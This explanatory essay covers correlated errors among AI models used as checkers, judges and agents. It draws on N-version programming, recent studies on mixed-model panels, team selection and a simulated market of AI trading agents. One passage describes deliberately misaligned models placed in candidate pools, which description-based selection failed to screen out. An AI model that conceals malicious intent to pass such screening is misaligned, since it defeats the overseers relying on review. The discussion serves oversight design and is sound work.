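If one objection is enough to stop an order, panel A lets through 1% of bad certificates and panel B lets through 5.5%. If the majority decides, panel A lets through 14.5%, which is worse than a single checker, while panel B still lets through 5.5%. A buyer choosing between them needs to know how often each combination of checkers fails together, and needs a rule for handling disagreements.

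The same difficulty appears in Guneet Kohli's data, where all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. We would expect fewer than one such item if the judges' errors were independent, and about 105 if the panel were equivalent to two independent judges. On 29 of the 51 items, all nine gave the same wrong answer, so a person could not have detected the error from their votes. On the other 22, the judges were split between different wrong answers.

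Joint failures can also rise while average performance barely changes. In *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, Zinner (2026) sent damaged records to eight model services. Either all eight received the same damage, or each received its own random draw from the same pool of errors. The average failure rate was 59.9% with shared damage and 59.2% with separate draws, but the share of records that all eight failed to repair was 7.0% with shared damage and 4.6% with separate draws. The main result did not meet the study's preset standard for confirmation, so the effect is tentative. If it holds, the furniture maker might benefit from having one checker read the supplier's copy of a certificate and another fetch the certifier's copy.

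### What programmers learned first

Engineers tried this idea on software decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs that passed 200 trial cases then ran on a million random inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson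 Experiment*.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already given a theoretical reason to expect such a result. Their key idea, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains it, was that some inputs are harder than others. Keeping programmers apart stops them from copying one another's slips, but they all still face the same hard inputs. In the theory,

chance that both versions fail = (average failure rate)² + variance of the failure rate across inputs

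The earlier example of easy and hard certificates follows this formula. Each agent missed 10% on average and the variance was 0.0225, so the share that both missed was 0.1² + 0.0225 = 0.0325, or 3.25%.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the theory to versions made by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose the buyer misses 40% of blurred scans and the reviewer misses 40% of foreign-language certificates. Each kind makes up a fifth of the bad certificates, the two don't overlap, and each agent misses 2.5% of all other bad certificates. Each agent then misses 10% of bad certificates overall, but only 0.44% get past both, less than half the 1% expected if their misses were independent. A pair with different weaknesses could therefore do better than two independent checkers.

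Small differences in how programmers work probably won't produce such a pair. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes to the development environment would do little to reduce shared faults. The nearest equivalent of such a change for AI agents is a new prompt.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents. Five coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, used a total of 23 models to write the interceptor program in three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the trial cases. At least two of them failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

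Many of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that covers them. Several agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger when the points lie nearly in a line. Among pairs of imperfect programs, 65% of those written with the same coding tool failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 55% of those written with different tools.

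Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times. Much of the benefit therefore came from outvoting a few very bad programs, and a buyer who already had one of the 27 programs that never failed would have gained nothing from voting.

### Mixed teams and the best single model

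*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of models, languages and prompts. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. The researchers compared the gain from voting with the gain expected if failures were independent.

| What the five versions had in common | Share of the possible gain when it was the same | Share of the possible gain when it varied |
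|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompting strategy | 42% | 44% |

Changing models helped most and changing prompts hardly helped, as the 1990 result would suggest. Even the least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, failed together more often than chance would predict, so these tests found no pair like the buyer and reviewer with opposite weaknesses. Different failures sometimes had the same cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them relied on the size of a grid and ignored its layout.

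No combination beat the best model alone. The best pair solved 97% of the test problems, compared with 98% for GPT-OSS by itself. Guneet Kohli's panel likewise scored 6.5 points below its best judge on one set of questions and 2.5 points below on another.

A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member even when the members' errors are independent. If one checker is right 95% of the time and two others 80% of the time, their majority is right 94.4% of the time. Three checkers that are each right 90% of the time reach 97.2%. Mixing therefore works best among models of similar quality. It can also protect a buyer from relying on a weak model when it doesn't know which one reads certificates best, since finding out requires a set of certificates with known answers.

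Other comparisons favour mixed teams more clearly:

- The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed every one of its judges, although its 21 configurations were worth fewer than three independent votes.
- In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models from other families was better at picking the right answer than the model that had written the candidates. In one comparison, it won on six of seven benchmarks and tied on the other, with a largest gain of 20 points. This doesn't isolate the effect of lineage, because the panel also had more votes.
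- *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared debating teams from one family with teams that mixed Qwen, Llama and Ministral. On difficult general-knowledge questions, mixing raised the limit on effective team size from 1.18 to 1.86.
- On a test of formal logic, *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that a mixed team of eight beat the best single model by 14.28 points. That was the largest gain in the comparison.

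Mixed groups thus usually do better than groups of copies of one model, but they are sometimes better and sometimes worse than the best single model. For a furniture maker that already uses a strong purchasing agent, giving several models equal votes may be the wrong design. The company could instead have a second model review each order and send it to a person if it objects. A correct order would then still go through after an objection, as long as the person sided with the purchasing agent.

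### Choosing members by their record

Which models are on a team can matter as much as whether the team is mixed. *You're Hired* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing four collaborators from pools of 10 and 32 models. Some methods used the models' published descriptions, and others used observed behaviour, such as which test questions each model got right. In one method, a recruiter model interviewed the candidates.

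Methods based on observed ability were the safest choice overall, but results varied widely with how the team worked together. A team of the four models with the most different descriptions scored 21.7% on school mathematics when a router sent each question to one member, and 87.9% when the members revised a shared draft. The best single model scored 82.9%, and no team beat it when a router assigned the questions. On questions that invite common misconceptions, several teams easily beat the best single model.

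Expanding the larger pool from 8 candidate models to 16 improved the results of some selection methods, but expanding it to 32 brought little further gain or made teams worse. Methods that look only for difference tend to pick weak models, because weak models make unusual mistakes.

Cao and colleagues also put up to six misaligned models, which other researchers had deliberately trained to behave badly, into a pool of ten. The misaligned models' descriptions looked harmless, and choosing by description kept them out about as well as choosing at random. Choosing by interview kept them out best, but the interviews scored ability, so they might not catch a model that is both capable and malicious.

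Two other studies chose team members by how their errors overlapped. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) combined each model's quality with measures of how differently it failed and answered, and these teams consistently beat teams chosen for quality alone. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and swapped at most two members. This raised the variety of errors by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The removed judges ranked between first and sixth in accuracy and their replacements between 15th and 32nd, but the swaps still helped because the strong judges' errors had overlapped.

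### Limits set by shared training data

A developer could also try to make models that fail on different cases, but they may all fail on a rare type of case that their shared training data lacks. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data needed to reduce the chance of such a joint failure to γ grows with log(1/γ).

If one certificate in 1,000 is of the rare type, as in the earlier example, a collection needs about 4,600 certificates before the chance that it lacks the type falls to 1%, and about 6,900 before it falls to 0.1%. Each further tenfold cut takes about 2,300 more. This growth is slow enough to be manageable for a developer that can collect more data, but training a tenth model on the old collection doesn't reduce the chance that the type is missing.

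Retraining on the same data with new random seeds helps when the training method is "replicable", meaning that with a fixed seed it almost always produces the same model from different samples of data. Such a method's errors depend little on the sample, so they must come mostly from the seed, and new seeds lead to errors on other cases. The chance that every rerun fails on a given case then shrinks exponentially with the number of reruns. These theorems apply to classifiers that answer yes or no, and training a language model is very different.

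### When the danger is acting at the same time

Agents can cause harm by acting together, whether or not they are wrong. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Saurabh Kohli (2026) simulated a stock market in which AI agents manage clients' savings. Each agent's opinions about 20 shares depend partly on its AI provider. The agents also follow automatic safety rules. Half sell when prices become too volatile, and 30% halve their holdings after a 15% loss.

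When agents held 5% of the market and one provider served 80% of them, the agents' own trading pushed the market down by about 1.4% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The table shows how each remedy changed this figure.

| Change | Effect on the worst market falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | No measurable change |
| Random noise in each agent's opinions | Up to 12% larger |
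| Spreading each sale over five days | 24% smaller |
| Limiting the agents' trading once it passes a threshold | 35% smaller |
| Giving agents different thresholds and risk settings | 52% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

An agent that prefers one share to another sells the second and buys the first, which leaves the overall market roughly unchanged. The safety rules make many agents sell everything at once. Changing providers altered the agents' opinions but not the safety rules. Adding noise multiplied trading and cost clients up to 2.3% a year.

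That null result depends on the simulation's assumption that a provider affects an agent's opinions but not its safety rules. Adding providers therefore couldn't have made the rules more varied. If agents running on Claude wrote themselves different rules from agents running on GPT, mixing lineages might spread out the selling. The simulated agents also weren't language models, and the simulation covered only large American companies.

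False information from one provider did more damage when that provider was dominant. A five-day error at the dominant provider pushed the market down by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% for the same error at one of ten equal providers. An error that reached every provider did about the same damage regardless of the number of providers. The combined limits on automation roughly halved that damage, from 1.22% to 0.64%.

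In the hinge market, too, if a thousand purchasing agents all drop a supplier when its rating falls below 4.0, one bad week could bankrupt a sound factory, even if the agents run on five model lineages. Different thresholds would spread out the cancellations. But if a supplier's hinges are dangerous, every buyer should stop buying them at once.

### What mixing costs

A second checker that errs independently catches more bad certificates, but it also raises more false alarms, which go to a person. Suppose each checker wrongly objects to 5% of good orders and either can stop an order. A copy of the same model objects to the same orders, so the total stays at 5%. An independent checker objects mostly to different orders, so together the two hold up 9.75% of good orders.

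Mixed teams can also work together badly. In the elections described earlier, agents that saw one another's model families took longer to decide and failed more often. One team of agents tested by Cao and colleagues scored 21.7% under one procedure and 87.9% under another, which suggests that a company has to test the members and the procedure together.

Every extra provider is another place for an attacker to get in, and another company that sees the furniture maker's orders. If each provider has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, and the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one breach is 3.9% with four providers. If any one model can approve an order, an attacker needs to breach only the weakest provider to get a bad order through. If models from two lineages must both approve an order, an attacker who controls one lineage can block orders but can't get a bad one through.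 For the market as a whole, more providers mean more frequent but smaller incidents, as in the example of four lineages.

### Ways to keep the useful part

The most direct remedy is to assign a reviewer from a different model lineage, because this doesn't rely on the agents' preferences. The furniture maker's software sends each order to a reviewer that the purchasing agent didn't choose. Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest that cross-lineage review works better than a second run of the same model. To save money, a company could assign outside reviewers only to expensive orders and a random sample of the rest. The sample would show whether cheap orders contain the same errors.

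Neutral defaults act at an earlier stage, when an agent picks its tools. Drawing at random from suitable tools spread out agents' choices in the experiment described above, and running Claude outside its coding wrapper removed most of its preference for Anthropic's kit. Neither experiment followed a population of agents to see whether clusters formed more slowly. A default also can't be more neutral than the list of tools it draws from, and the developer that writes the wrapper has a commercial reason to favour its own products.

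Companies can measure how much models' errors overlap instead of counting vendors. The furniture maker would test candidate reviewers on old certificates with known answers, including those its purchasing agent got wrong. If the agent had missed 100 of 1,000 bad certificates, the company would check how many of those 100 each candidate also missed.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad certificates missed overall | 80 | 120 |
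| Of the agent's 100 misses, how many the reviewer also misses | 60 | 30 |
| Bad certificates that get past both | 60 | 30 |

Reviewer B is the better one to pair with the agent, even though it is the weaker model. However, the test requires many cases, because with only 50 bad certificates the agent would miss about five, too few to tell the reviewers apart.

Such a test can't rule out very rare joint failures. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 bad certificates gets past both agents, a company would need to test them on about 30,000 bad certificates without a single joint miss. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to N-version programming in safety-critical systems, arguing in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish that versions fail independently at extremely low failure rates.

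Measurements also go out of date when a developer updates a model. Repeated testing may reduce variety, a trade-off that *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines for human-written programs. If every developer corrects its model against the same test certificates, the models improve, but their remaining errors may be those the test didn't cover.

### Hidden names and accountability

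Hiding model families from the agents stopped groups from splitting in the elections, but auditors would still need the record of providers that Del Giudice and colleagues proposed. If bad hinges reach customers, the furniture maker has to find out which reviewer approved the certificate, which model it ran on and what else that reviewer approved.

Hiding names also makes it harder for agents to hold one another to account. A purchasing agent that knows its partner only as "reviewer 2" can't warn other buyers about it. A permanent pseudonym would let a reviewer build a reputation, but agents could come to favour familiar pseudonyms just as they favoured colours. Using a new pseudonym for each order prevents this favouritism, but also prevents reviewers from building a reputation.

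One compromise is to show the agent a reviewer's tested record on similar certificates but not the reviewer's name, and to give the full identity to a person or an auditor on request. The agent could then choose reviewers on merit. None of the experiments described here tested this, and a distinctive record could still identify the reviewer to the agent.

A single company can keep its own register of identities, but an open market needs someone trusted to keep it. If a model developer ran the register, it would know which of its rivals' agents were reviewing whose orders. An independent trade association would have less of a conflict of interest, but an attacker who broke into its register would learn who checks whom. Researchers would also benefit from the register, because auditors could use it to measure which lineages actually fail together on live orders.

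| Measure | What researchers have tested | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned cross-lineage review | Mixed groups beat groups of copies on code and questions | Assigning reviewers across an open market |
| Neutral defaults | Random choice evened out tool use, and removing a wrapper changed an agent's picks | Showing that this prevents clusters |
| Hidden names with records | Hiding names stopped groups from splitting | Keeping the records and giving auditors access |
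| Measured error overlap | Teams chosen this way did better on benchmarks | Using it on real orders and repeating it after updates |
| Varied thresholds and slower actions | Market falls shrank in a simulation | Trying it with language-model agents |

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* suggests treating a panel's unanimous agreement as a possible warning sign when a case is new or ambiguous. Guneet Kohli's judges lend this some support, since their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. But their split verdicts were wrong 37% of the time, so a company with few people to review orders should send them the disputed ones first. Gradient Institute also recommends other kinds of checks, such as human review and fixed rules. For the furniture maker, a fixed rule could be an automatic lookup in the certifier's database.

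### What regulators ask for

Financial supervisors have mostly issued warnings. Saurabh Kohli cites reports in which the Bank of England, the Financial Stability Board, the International Monetary Fund and the International Organization of Securities Commissions identify herding or concentration as ways AI could threaten financial stability. Stock exchanges already halt trading after large falls, a safeguard that dates from the 1987 crash and works whichever models traders use.

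Two European laws come closer to the subject. The AI Act of 2024 names technical redundancy, such as backup systems, as one way to make high-risk AI robust. As adopted, it doesn't require the backup to have different weaknesses from the system it backs up, so a second copy of the same model could count. The Digital Operational Resilience Act of 2022 requires banks and other financial firms to consider concentration before they hand an important function to a technology provider. They must consider whether they could replace the provider and whether they already depend on it elsewhere.

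The IETF, a standards body, has left agent selection out of its work on discovery, so that work won't specify which reviewer an agent should use.

Concentration rules address the failure or loss of a supplier, so it makes sense for them to count suppliers. But the number of suppliers is a poor guide to whether their models share errors, since the Google and Writer models made nearly identical mistakes.
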